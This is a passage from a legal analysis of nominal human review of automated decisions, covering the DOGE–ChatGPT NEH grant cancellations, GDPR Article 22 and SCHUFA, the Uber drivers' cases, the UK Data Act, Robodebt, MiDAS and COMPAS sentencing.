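He would still have had no legal power to cancel anything. Congress gave authority over NEH grants to the agency's chair, advised by the council, and gave none to DOGE. The government had told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's role was "purely advisory". A real decision by McDonald might have helped. The plaintiffs would then have had to argue that even the chair could not withdraw grants already awarded because the agency's priorities had changed. That is a harder argument, since a federal regulation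 lets agencies do this "to the extent authorized by law". The judge thought the statute pointed towards decisions about individual grantees who had failed to comply, but she did not need to settle how far a chair's power goes. The quality of the decision was irrelevant to this ground, which depended only on who had made it.

A more careful review would not have fixed the free speech problem either. The judge held that the NEH pays for its grantees' own expression and does not use them to deliver a government message, so officials may not withdraw a grant because they dislike the viewpoint they see in it. If Fox had been careful, he would have left the grants for the Roman laws and the Dutch house off his list. The remaining grants would have been ones that did express the disfavoured view, and the First Amendment forbids the government to punish people for expressing it. The government argued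 that the court would have to examine each grant to see whether the DEI label was right. McMahon replied that it made no difference, because the label led to cancellation whether it was right or wrong.

By the judge's count, 1,057 grants lost their funding because of a DEI label. DOGE cancelled the remaining 400 or so without one, because they dated from the Biden administration. She held that this was also unconstitutional, as discrimination based on perceived political association. Reading ChatGPT's output more carefully could not have prevented these cancellations, because they depended only on the date of the award.

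Human review might have helped most with equal protection. The government needs a compelling reason to classify by race or religion, and a strong one to classify by sex. Often the only reason in ChatGPT's explanations was the group that a project was about. It flagged a documentary on the Colfax massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War, because the event had "significantly impacted Black civil rights". It flagged a discussion series about Chinese American veterans, although it had answered "No" for the project on West Texas veterans. A reviewer who knew the law and compared the two veterans' projects could have seen the problem.

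Fox testified that he took no steps to ensure that ChatGPT's idea of DEI would not discriminate by race. He also testified that he agreed with its answer on the Colfax film because the film was "focused on a singular race", so more time for review would presumably not have changed his decision. Before he used ChatGPT, he had already singled out many of the same groups in his own keyword list. Human review can correct a tool's discrimination only if the reviewer applies a different standard, and Fox's standard seems to have been much the same.

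The equal protection ruling may also be the most likely to be reversed on appeal. DOGE sorted projects by subject, so a white historian could lose a grant for a book about Black history. The judge treated this sorting as classification by race, but another court might see it as a choice between topics and judge it under free speech law instead.

The judge did not decide the claim that best fits the carelessness in this case. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts can set aside an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if, for example, the agency did not examine the relevant information or explain its decision satisfactorily. The plaintiffs made this claim, and the facts seem to support it strongly. But recent emergency orders from the Supreme Court suggest that such claims about cancelled grants may belong in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialised court that hears contract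 claims for money against the government. Even the Authors Guild conceded that the orders appeared to block this part of its case. Since the plaintiffs had already won everything the judge could give them, she left the claim undecided. She therefore did not rule that the officials' clear failure to review the AI output was itself unlawful.

The judgment has even less direct effect on private companies, because the constitutional rules on speech and equal protection restrain government, and an insurer does not need an act of Congress to refuse a claim. The policyholder whose insurer approves 400 refusals a day would have to find a duty of review elsewhere, such as in his policy or in a statute. European data protection law does attach consequences to a lack of human involvement, but this judgment has no bearing on that test.

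### The reversals that never happened

The opinion is more useful as a guide to proving whether a review took place. The evidence in it that applies most readily to other cases is the record of how often people rejected the software's output and what happened when they did.

Fox never rejected a "Yes" from the tool, which on its own could mean either that the tool was accurate or that he did not check its answers carefully. But the plaintiffs questioned McDonald under oath about samples of the output, and he disagreed with several. The tool also counted Roman law as DEI. An attentive reader would have found plenty to reject, so the tool's accuracy cannot explain Fox's record.

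The direction of the reversals also matters. Roughly 400 unlabelled grants were cancelled and only about 40 were spared, so a "No" from ChatGPT cannot have protected many projects. McDonald's email also implies that the cancellation list included grants whose rationale showed no link to DEI. Fox and Cavanaugh were apparently willing to depart from the software when that meant cancelling more grants. A company could likewise report a healthy-looking override rate by counting cases where staff refused claims that the software would have paid, so a claimant would learn more from how often staff overturned a refusal.

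McDonald's objections show another weakness of such records. He told DOGE that some of the grants should be kept, and a log of comments would have recorded this as human oversight, even though it had no effect. Oversight should be judged by whether it changed the result.

Once the plaintiffs had shown how the lists came about, the government had to answer with evidence of its own, and the obvious evidence was an example of a "Yes" that Fox had rejected. One such example would have weakened the finding that DOGE adopted ChatGPT's rationales wholesale, but it would not have been enough, because DOGE would still have lacked the power to cancel grants.

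The judge also thought it critical that Fox and Cavanaugh had not opened the applications. She reasoned that McDonald lacked real authority because he could recommend but not overrule, and could not explain the results. Her reasoning suggests that a real reviewer reads the underlying file, can change the outcome and can later give reasons for it. But she was describing a review that failed, not setting out what a good one requires. These points overlap with the tests from the ICO and the California agency, which is some reason to think other courts would find them natural.

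Requirements about knowledge, experience or time are harder to infer from her opinion. She mentions that McDonald did not know about ChatGPT, that nobody had defined DEI, that the two DOGE officials knew nothing about the humanities and that they used what Cavanaugh called "pressure tactics" to speed things up. These facts make the process look worse, but none of her three grounds depends on them. She does not estimate how long anyone spent on a grant.

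### The orders and the appeals

McMahon declared the cancellations unlawful, ordered the government to withdraw the letters, and barred it from using them as a reason to give the money to anyone else. The order also covers grant holders who had not sued, because she allowed the Authors Guild's case to proceed as a class action. She did not order the government to pay, so a grantee who still receives nothing may have to bring a separate claim in the Court of Federal Claims. The NEH can still end particular grants on lawful, individual grounds, so careful review could matter a good deal in future cancellations.

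The case is now before the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The court is considering whether the cancellations violated equal protection, according to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a case page from the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group. An appeal does not automatically suspend an injunction, so the government would need a court to grant a stay. The scholarly associations are separately appealing over closed NEH offices and eliminated programmes, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding*. The judge dismissed those claims in 2025, and they do not concern ChatGPT.

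If the Second Circuit rejected only the equal protection ruling, the other two grounds would still support the judgment. The "chosen instrument" passage would also stand, because it is in the free speech part of the opinion.

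## Decisions based solely on automated processing in European law

In the European Union, a person can sometimes win a case just by showing that nobody read their file, which was not enough for the grant holders in New York. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision seriously affects them. The duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. Only human beings have the right, so a university that lost a grant could not rely on it.

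### What Article 22 requires

The leading judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023), which lawyers call SCHUFA after the credit agency involved. It divides the rule into three conditions, all of which must be met.

There must first be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble mentions online recruitment without human intervention and the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The Court interprets the term broadly to cover many kinds of acts that affect a person.

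The decision must also be based "solely" on automated processing. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, says this word has long caused concern. A literal reading would let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee click "confirm".

Finally, the decision must have legal effects or affect the person "similarly significantly". Cancelling someone's insurance policy has a legal effect. Refusing a loan may not change the applicant's legal rights, but it can still affect the applicant significantly. A film recommendation normally has neither kind of effect.

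If all three conditions are met, the decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The Court calls this a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break the rule even if nobody complains. An organisation relying on contract or consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide the same protections and also require sound statistical methods and measures against error and discrimination.

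A decision based on sensitive data, such as information about health, also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. If the invented insurer with 400 refusals a day were a European health insurer, and a court found its employee's review to be nominal, its contract with the policyholder would not be enough to justify the refusals.

LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's public sector, explains that human review matters at two points. Review before the decision determines whether the rule on solely automated decisions applies. Human intervention afterwards is a safeguard for people who have already received an automated decision. Offering an appeal to a person does not turn an automated refusal into a human decision.

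### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in the judgment as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the actual decisions.

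The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ challenged this in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU Court whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. In this procedure the EU Court interprets the law and the national court then applies it, so the ruling did not find that SCHUFA had acted unlawfully.

On 7 December 2023 the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced this probability automatically. The remaining condition was that the decision significantly affect the person, and for this the Court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost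 all cases".

The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If the score were only preparation for the bank's decision, the agency would not have to follow Article 22 or give applicants the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR requires in such cases. The bank might owe applicants an explanation, but it generally would not know how the agency had calculated the score, so they might not get one from either company. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the Court later ruled on what the "meaningful information" must contain.

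Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment as applying Article 22 even where bank staff are involved, if they follow the score in almost all cases. That is right about the result, but the Court did not decide whether the bank's refusal was solely automated. It assessed automation at the agency, where no person was involved, and considered the bank's behaviour only to measure how much the score mattered. SCHUFA therefore does not avoid Article 22 just because a bank employee signs every refusal, but it might if the employee often disagrees with the score.

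As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, a credit score is not obviously a decision, and the Court relied on the national court's description of how lenders use it. Under this reasoning, the same score could count as a decision at one bank but not at another, depending on how each bank uses it. A credit agency would therefore have to find out how its customers use its scores to know whether it is complying with Article 22.

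According to the law firm Michalsons, the case then returned to Wiesbaden, where the court had to decide whether a German exception allowed the scoring. The Wiesbaden judges had already expressed serious doubts about the German statute because it regulates how scores are used but not how they are produced.

### 990 refusals or 700

The Court did not say what percentage counts as drawing strongly on a score. Suppose an agency sends scores to a bank, 1,000 applicants fall below the bank's cut-off, and bank staff make the final decisions. The Court did not specify whether staff would be drawing strongly on the scores if they refused 990 of these applicants, or if they refused 700.

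If a lender refuses 990 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, the situation looks like the one in SCHUFA, since 99% is "almost all" in the ordinary sense. If it refuses 700, the other 300 got a loan despite their low score, so the agency has a much better argument that the score did not determine the result. But the refusal rate alone is not enough to decide either case.

The refusal rate below the cut-off needs to be compared with the rate above it. If staff refuse only 5% of applicants above the cut-off, falling below it raises an applicant's chance of refusal from 5% to 99%. If the bank has almost stopped lending and also refuses 98% of those above the cut-off, the score makes hardly any difference. The same comparison can strengthen the case against the bank with 700 refusals, because an increase from 5% to 70% is large, and a court could call that strong reliance even though 70% is not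 "almost all cases".

The staff may also have good reasons for agreeing with the score. People with low scores often have debts or irregular income that an employee can see in the application. The bank could test this by giving staff 100 of the files without the scores. If they still refuse 97, they probably were not relying on the score much. If they refuse only 60, the score seems to account for about 39 of the 99 refusals expected when they see the scores.

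An average can hide differences in how groups are treated. Staff might refuse the 600 lowest-scoring applicants without opening their files, then study the other 400 carefully and refuse 100 of them. Of the 700 people refused, those 600 have as good a claim as anyone at the stricter bank. It also matters how the 300 successful applicants got their loans. If a second program approved them because they were existing customers, no person judged anybody's application.

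A court should also ask what information the staff could see. SCHUFA kept the factors and weights behind its scores secret, so an employee who receives such a score has no grounds for disagreeing with it unless she also has other information.

If the bank calculates the score itself, the gap that worried the Court is smaller, because one company holds the information and makes the decision. Whether the bank's staff really review the cases then matters more.

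### The Uber and Ola drivers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had faced that question eight months before SCHUFA. On 4 April 2023 it gave three judgments on requests for information by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights*, most of the drivers worked in the UK, and the non-profit Worker Info Exchange brought the appeal in support of them.

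In one of the cases, Uber had deactivated the accounts of four drivers. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber sent them notices accusing them of fraud, without any personal contact. They could no longer work through the app and lost significant income, so the effect on them was hard to dispute.

Uber argued that specialist employees had investigated the suspected fraud and made the decisions themselves. The court was not satisfied that their role had been more than symbolic. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, stresses that the judges specified what genuine human involvement should include. The company has to show both that a team exists and what its members did in the driver's case. The lack of contact with the driver makes this harder, because an employee who never asks for an explanation will mostly see the evidence that the fraud software has selected.

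The other two judgments were about everyday management of drivers. One concerned Uber's "batched matching", which pairs drivers with passengers, its "upfront pricing" and its average driver ratings, according to WageIndicator. In the Ola case, drivers wanted to know about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the allocation of journeys, as WageIndicator reports. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists the decisions across the three cases that met the legal test for automated decision-making:

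- assigning rides
- calculating prices
- rating drivers
- calculating fraud probability scores
- deactivating accounts.

Most of these decisions affect a driver less than losing an account would. EU Law Analysis (2021) explains that when a lower court considered the cases in 2021, a central issue was whether the decisions affected drivers significantly enough. A driver loses very little by missing one ride, but the same software assigns every ride, so it can greatly affect the driver's income over a few months. The inclusion of the fraud score also anticipated SCHUFA, since a score affects a driver only when a person or system acts on it.

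The drivers' main gain was access to information. The court ruled that Uber could not cite trade secrecy to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In October 2023 a further ruling, on the dismissal of one driver from Portugal and one from the UK, found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each additional day.

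The GDPR helps people who challenge automated decisions because it requires controllers to be able to show that they comply. A European company that keeps no record of what its reviewers did may lose because it cannot prove that they reviewed anything. The plaintiffs in the humanities grants case, by contrast, had to obtain thousands of government documents before they could show that the review had been nominal.

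### The British test

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since rewritten Article 22. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), fully in force since 5 February 2026, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". At least in principle, this settles the old worry that a decision could escape the rules just because an employee clicked "confirm".

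The Act does not define "meaningful". It requires only that one consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, stating that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement, so a future government could declare whether a certain type of quick check is enough.

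Another part of section 80 sets a different test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process offers no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would therefore fall outside that definition if an officer could have intervened but never did. Under the same test, the insurer's refusals would not be entirely automated either, even if the employee approved all 400 without reading one. The ordinary British test requires human involvement that actually happened and was meaningful.

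Parliament also changed the law to generally allow solely automated decisions, provided the organisation tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A car insurer in London may therefore let software refuse a claim for a dented door without human review if it provides these safeguards. The restrictions are tighter for sensitive data, so a health insurer that wants to do the same with medical records will usually need explicit consent or a legal basis grounded in substantial public interest.

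The ICO's updated guidance was still a draft in the spring, and the consultation closed on 29 May 2026, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making*. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* reports that under the draft, human involvement must be active and not tokenistic. The draft also treats a wide range of decisions as significant, including dynamic pricing and recommendations that nudge teenagers towards content promoting unhealthy eating. The final version was expected later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice, according to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*.

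British judges do not have to follow SCHUFA, because the EU Court decided it after the UK had left, but they may take it into account. If a British court did not treat a credit score itself as a decision, an applicant would have to show that the lender's own staff had no meaningful involvement in the lending decision.

### Proposals to change Article 22

The EU may also loosen its rule. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to reduce the cost of complying with digital laws (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). It would have changed Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions to a rule that allows automated decisions under certain conditions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to this change.

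National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, were not convinced either. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from April, presents a compromise that keeps the prohibition but makes the contract exception easier to use. At present, one can argue that an automated loan refusal is never "necessary" for a contract, because an employee could have read the application. The draft in the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 22 June, rejects this argument. Under the draft, an organisation could automate a decision even if a person could take it, but if several automated methods were equally effective, it should use the least intrusive one.

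EDRi's concern would remain if this wording became law. Most people who apply for a loan, an insurance policy or a job are seeking a contract, so a broad contract exception would cover many of the decisions that matter most. In practice, a prohibition with such a wide exception could differ fairly little from a permission with safeguards.

The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament should settle its own position in February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Only then can negotiations between the institutions begin (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Until they agree and the new law takes effect, courts must apply Article 22 as it stands.

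### The AI Act's oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard or override the output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include many used for hiring and credit scoring.

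These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May, Parliament and the Council agreed to move the start date to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas that include employment and education, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports. Parliament voted on the change on 16 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*, and the Council planned to approve it on 29 June. A job applicant rejected by software today therefore cannot yet rely on the oversight duty.

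Even when the duty applies, it will not replace Article 22. A trained employee could oversee a hiring tool well by checking its error rates every week and switching it off when something looks wrong. But she would not have considered any particular applicant, so the rejections would still be solely automated decisions.

### Token reviewers

Because Article 22 covers only solely automated decisions, it gives organisations a reason to add a human reviewer who does very little. If an insurer pays an employee €240 a day to approve 400 refusals, each approval costs 60 cents. If such approval were enough to avoid the rule, policyholders would be worse off than with no reviewer, because software would still effectively make the decision but they would lose the right under Article 22 to demand human intervention and contest it.

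Courts and regulators can look at what the reviewer actually does, as the Amsterdam judges did with Uber, but only if someone investigates. A rejected applicant normally sees a letter, which will look the same whether an employee spent an hour on the file or two seconds. Employers can also misjudge the role of their tools in good faith. Many employers in the ICO's recruitment study described their tools as decision support, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, and may have underestimated how much the tools decided. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) also mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

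SCHUFA is a stronger reply where a separate company produces the score. If the score already counts as the decision, adding an employee at the bank does not protect the scoring agency unless she departs from the score often enough to reduce its influence.

The British reform reduces the incentive in another way. An organisation that may automate openly, as long as it provides safeguards, has less reason to pretend that a human reviews its decisions. But one of those safeguards is human intervention, which could also be a pretence. When the police rely on an exemption from the safeguards, for example to protect public security, the Act requires "meaningful human involvement" in reconsidering the decision. For ordinary organisations it requires only "human intervention", although ministers can add detail by regulation. LOTI argues that human review should always be timely, meaningful and competent,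 and a court may well read the safeguard that way. If it did not, an insurer could let software refuse the claims and have the same employee spend 72 seconds on each complaint.

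## When public bodies may hand decisions to a machine

A private insurer can mostly choose who decides its claims, but a public official often cannot, because the power to decide comes from a statute that names who holds it. That person must generally use the power personally or through someone the law allows to act for them. The rule applies to human substitutes as well as machines, and DOGE's staff broke it in the humanities grants case.

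Agencies with thousands of cases rely on staff authorised to decide on behalf of the official who holds the power. The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) describes a typical chain of authority. A statute lets the Commissioner of Taxation waive interest on unpaid tax. The Commissioner delegated this power to a deputy, and an officer in Hobart had authority to use it in the deputy's name.

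Software cannot hold an office, so an agency that automates the final decision needs another justification. It can argue that an official made the decision by setting a rule, and that the software only applied it. This argument is convincing for a fixed late fee, but much less so for a power to waive interest where this would be "fair and reasonable", because somebody has to consider the particular case. Alternatively, the legislature can provide that a program's output counts as the agency's decision, as Australia did for business names in 2011.

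People who challenge automated public decisions often object at once that the agency had no power to hand the decision to a machine, that they had no fair chance to respond, and that the result was wrong. Governments can fix one of these problems without fixing the others, so it helps to identify which one each case was mainly about.

### The letter nobody read

Joseph Pintarich filed several tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian tax office billed him for A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. Ian Celantano, a tax officer in Hobart, discussed the request with Pintarich and the accountant. He then entered some information into a template for bulk letters, and the system generated and sent a letter that he never read.

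In that letter the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest, by 30 January 2015. This was about A$318,000 less than the bill. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him that it had sent the letter in error, and in May 2016 it waived only part of the interest. Pintarich argued that it had already used its power to waive the interest in 2014 and could not decide again.

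All three appeal judges thought that the natural reading of the letter favoured Pintarich, but he lost by two to one. The majority held that a decision to waive interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward act that expresses it. The letter was therefore not a decision to waive interest, because Celantano had decided only to give Pintarich more time to pay. He had not considered whether to waive the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority.

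Justice Kerr dissented, judging the matter by outward facts. An authorised officer had done his normal job, and the result looked like a decision to anyone who received it. Kerr compared the letter to one that an official dictates and signs without noticing the typist's mistake. He thought it would cause great uncertainty if an agency could disown its letters because of what its staff had been thinking. He also warned that the link between decisions and human thought was fast becoming "an artefact of the past".

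Kerr seems to have the better argument. Someone who receives an official letter cannot know whether anyone thought about it, and under the majority's approach the agency benefits from its own inattention. If Celantano had read and approved the letter, Pintarich would probably have kept his A$318,000. Taken literally, the majority's test would also mean a fully automated refusal is not a decision, which could leave the person with nothing to challenge.

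The majority did not go that far. They accepted that their test might not suit every legal issue and thought such mix-ups were "unlikely to arise very often". The case is also a poor guide to systems that an agency designs to make decisions, because nobody intended this template to decide anything. The judgment still stands, however, and Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal that October because it had too little prospect of success (The Tax Institute, 2018).

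Pintarich might have done better with a different claim. He had to show that the letter was itself an exercise of statutory power, which was harder than showing, as Moffatt did against Air Canada, that a careless statement had cost him money. Late in the appeal, Pintarich tried to argue that the letter was a binding contract, or that the tax office could not go back on a statement he had relied on. The judges refused to consider either argument because the tax office might have called other evidence if he had raised them at trial.

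### Robodebt: dividing by 26

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, used software to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the software spread a person's income from tax records evenly over a period and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Anyone whose figures differed had to explain why. Those who did not supply enough information received a debt.

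An invented example shows the error. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights of the year, she correctly reports zero income and receives a benefit of A$550 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight.

Her income for the year is A$26,000. The software divides this by 26 and counts A$1,000 as undeclared income in each fortnight she was on benefits. That income would have reduced her benefit by A$425 a fortnight, so over 13 fortnights the software calculates a debt of A$5,525, although she owes nothing. The average also understates her income while she was working, but that does not help her, because she was not claiming a benefit then. Averaging is reliable for people with steady earnings, but people who move in and out of work are the most likely to need benefits.

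The scheme used average income, but the statute required the government to use a person's actual fortnightly income. In-house lawyers raised this problem in late 2014. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year avoided it by leaving out any mention of averaging and falsely stating that the way of assessing income would not change. A tribunal repeatedly rejected debts based on averages, but the scheme continued. The government wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

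The Commonwealth conceded in 2019 that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaging alone. De Silva, in *Robodebt scandal*, dates the declaration that the scheme was unlawful to the same year. A class action began that November, and on 11 June 2021 the court approved a settlement of about A$112 million. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, the money covered interest and legal costs. The government also agreed to declarations that some of its decisions were invalid.

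A public inquiry then released thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. They suggested that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. Two class members sought to reopen the settlement, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more:

- A$475 million in compensation
- A$60 million to administer the payments
- A$13.5 million in legal costs.

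Justice Beach approved the deal on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The average share is roughly A$3,500 after the company that funded the case takes its A$35 million commission. Beach called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration", but he was deciding whether the settlement was fair, and no court has tried the claim that officials knowingly or recklessly broke the law.

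The terms of the 2025 settlement show that the dispute had little to do with automation itself. The settlement compensates people whose debts came from income averaging, which would have been just as unlawful if a clerk had done it by hand. It gives nothing to people who answered the computer-generated notice with their real income details and had their debts calculated from those, even though the same software had selected them.

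### Fraud by questionnaire in Michigan

From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud among people who had claimed benefits. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described how it worked in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). When the software flagged a claim, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Not returning it or choosing certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud. The claimant had 30 days to protest before the finding became final.

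Grant Bauserman did protest when the agency demanded $19,910 from him in December 2014, but it seized his tax refund the following June, before resolving his objection. It cleared him in September 2015 and returned the money. Teddy Broe missed the deadline to protest because the agency had sent its notices to an online account he no longer used. It seized his refunds too, and cleared him six months later.

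Estimates of MiDAS's error rate vary. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported 93%, but from a review of only some of the cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives a fuller count. The agency re-examined 62,784 fraud cases in which the person had not appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator, or about 70% overall.

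These are rates of wrongful fraud findings. The agency maintains that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. This significantly qualifies the rates but does not excuse the findings, because fraud requires intent and a multiple-choice form is a crude way to establish it.

Investigators may account for some of the gap between the 85% and 44% error rates, but the agency did not assign cases to them at random, so they may simply have had stronger ones. Even 44% is very high for a process with a person in it. One reason may be that reviewers who accept a faulty rule repeat its errors. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's earlier announcement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covered a batch of cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of the reversals,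 the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, which was much the same mistake as Robodebt's.

### Notice, a hearing and damages

Bauserman and Broe already had their money back, but they argued in their lawsuit that the state should not have taken it without proper notice and a chance to be heard. Michigan's constitution, like the federal one, forbids the state to take property without "due process of law". They alleged that the questionnaires did not explain the agency's suspicions, and that MiDAS had no way to consider evidence people sent in.

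In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that people can claim damages from the state for such a violation, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or that branch already provides an adequate remedy. The majority found that neither exception applied. The ordinary benefits appeal was not an adequate remedy, because the plaintiffs were complaining about the seizure and not about a benefits calculation. Two of the three dissenters thought that only the legislature could create a right to damages. The third, Justice Clement, would have kept an older test that lets courts award damages in some cases, but she concluded that these plaintiffs did not meet it.

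The court assumed the allegations were true and sent the case back, so it did not find that MiDAS had violated anyone's rights. Three months later the parties announced a $20 million settlement. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

A parallel federal case against individual officials went worse for the claimants. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit let the due process claim proceed. It considered the right to a hearing before the state cuts off benefits well established, even when a computer triggers the cut. By 2023 only four plaintiffs remained, and the evidence showed that each had received notices, with time to appeal, months or years before the state took anything. Officials are immune from damages unless they break clearly established law, and no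 earlier case had ruled against a procedure like this one. The court therefore ruled for the officials without deciding whether the notices were constitutional.

Together, the two cases suggest that a claimant should sue the state itself, where its courts allow this, rather than the officials who introduced an automated procedure. The officials are protected if there is no close precedent, and a new kind of automated procedure is unlikely to have one.

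### A risk score in the courtroom

Judges also have powers they cannot give away, and sentencing is among the most important. In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The court received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that compares a defendant with a group of past offenders and rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales.

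The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecution still asked the judge to use them in sentencing. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk assessment, and imposed consecutive sentences that included six years in prison.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score along with other information, but the score must not be the deciding factor. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) lists this limit among the court's ground rules for later cases. Loomis's judge had given independent reasons for the sentence and, after Loomis challenged it, said he would have imposed the same one without the score.

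This formally leaves the decision with the judge, but the limit is hard to enforce. Few judges will say that they let a score decide a sentence, and a judge may not know how much the score influenced him. The EU Court in SCHUFA had evidence of how lenders generally treated low scores. A similar check here would compare the sentences of defendants with similar crimes and records but different scores. The Wisconsin court relied mainly on one judge's explanation of one sentence. Nothing contradicted that explanation, whereas the NEH chairman's own email undermined his claim that he made the final decision.

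### Italy's teachers

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, has gone further than Wisconsin and accepted software that produces the final decision. In 2016 the education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to schools across the country. It sent some of them to provinces far from home even though the places they had asked for had vacancies. A lower court ruled for the teachers, partly because the ministry had left the whole procedure to an algorithm that nobody outside the ministry knew. In its view, computers could only assist an official procedure.

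The Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019) held that public bodies should generally be encouraged to automate large, standardised procedures. The judges also saw no reason in principle to exclude discretionary decisions. Although the ruling is sometimes described as a ban on decisions by algorithm, it rejected only the ministry's defence of the algorithm in that case. MediaLaws calls this and two related rulings a "U-turn" from the earlier case law.

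They set two minimum conditions. First, the authority and the people affected must be able to know the rule that the software applies, including its priorities and the data it treats as relevant, and a supplier cannot keep these secret. Second, the decision must be attributable to the body that holds the legal power, which must be able to check whether the results are logical and lawful. Italy uses this second condition to address the delegation problem, so the ministry may use an algorithm to decide as long as it can still control and answer for the results.

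That rule is sensible for assigning teachers by objective criteria such as seniority, but it is less clear how an authority could satisfy it with a model whose reasoning its own staff cannot follow. The judges generally approved of automation, but they also cited Article 22 of the GDPR, so automated decisions still need a legal basis and safeguards where that article applies.

### What new statutes change

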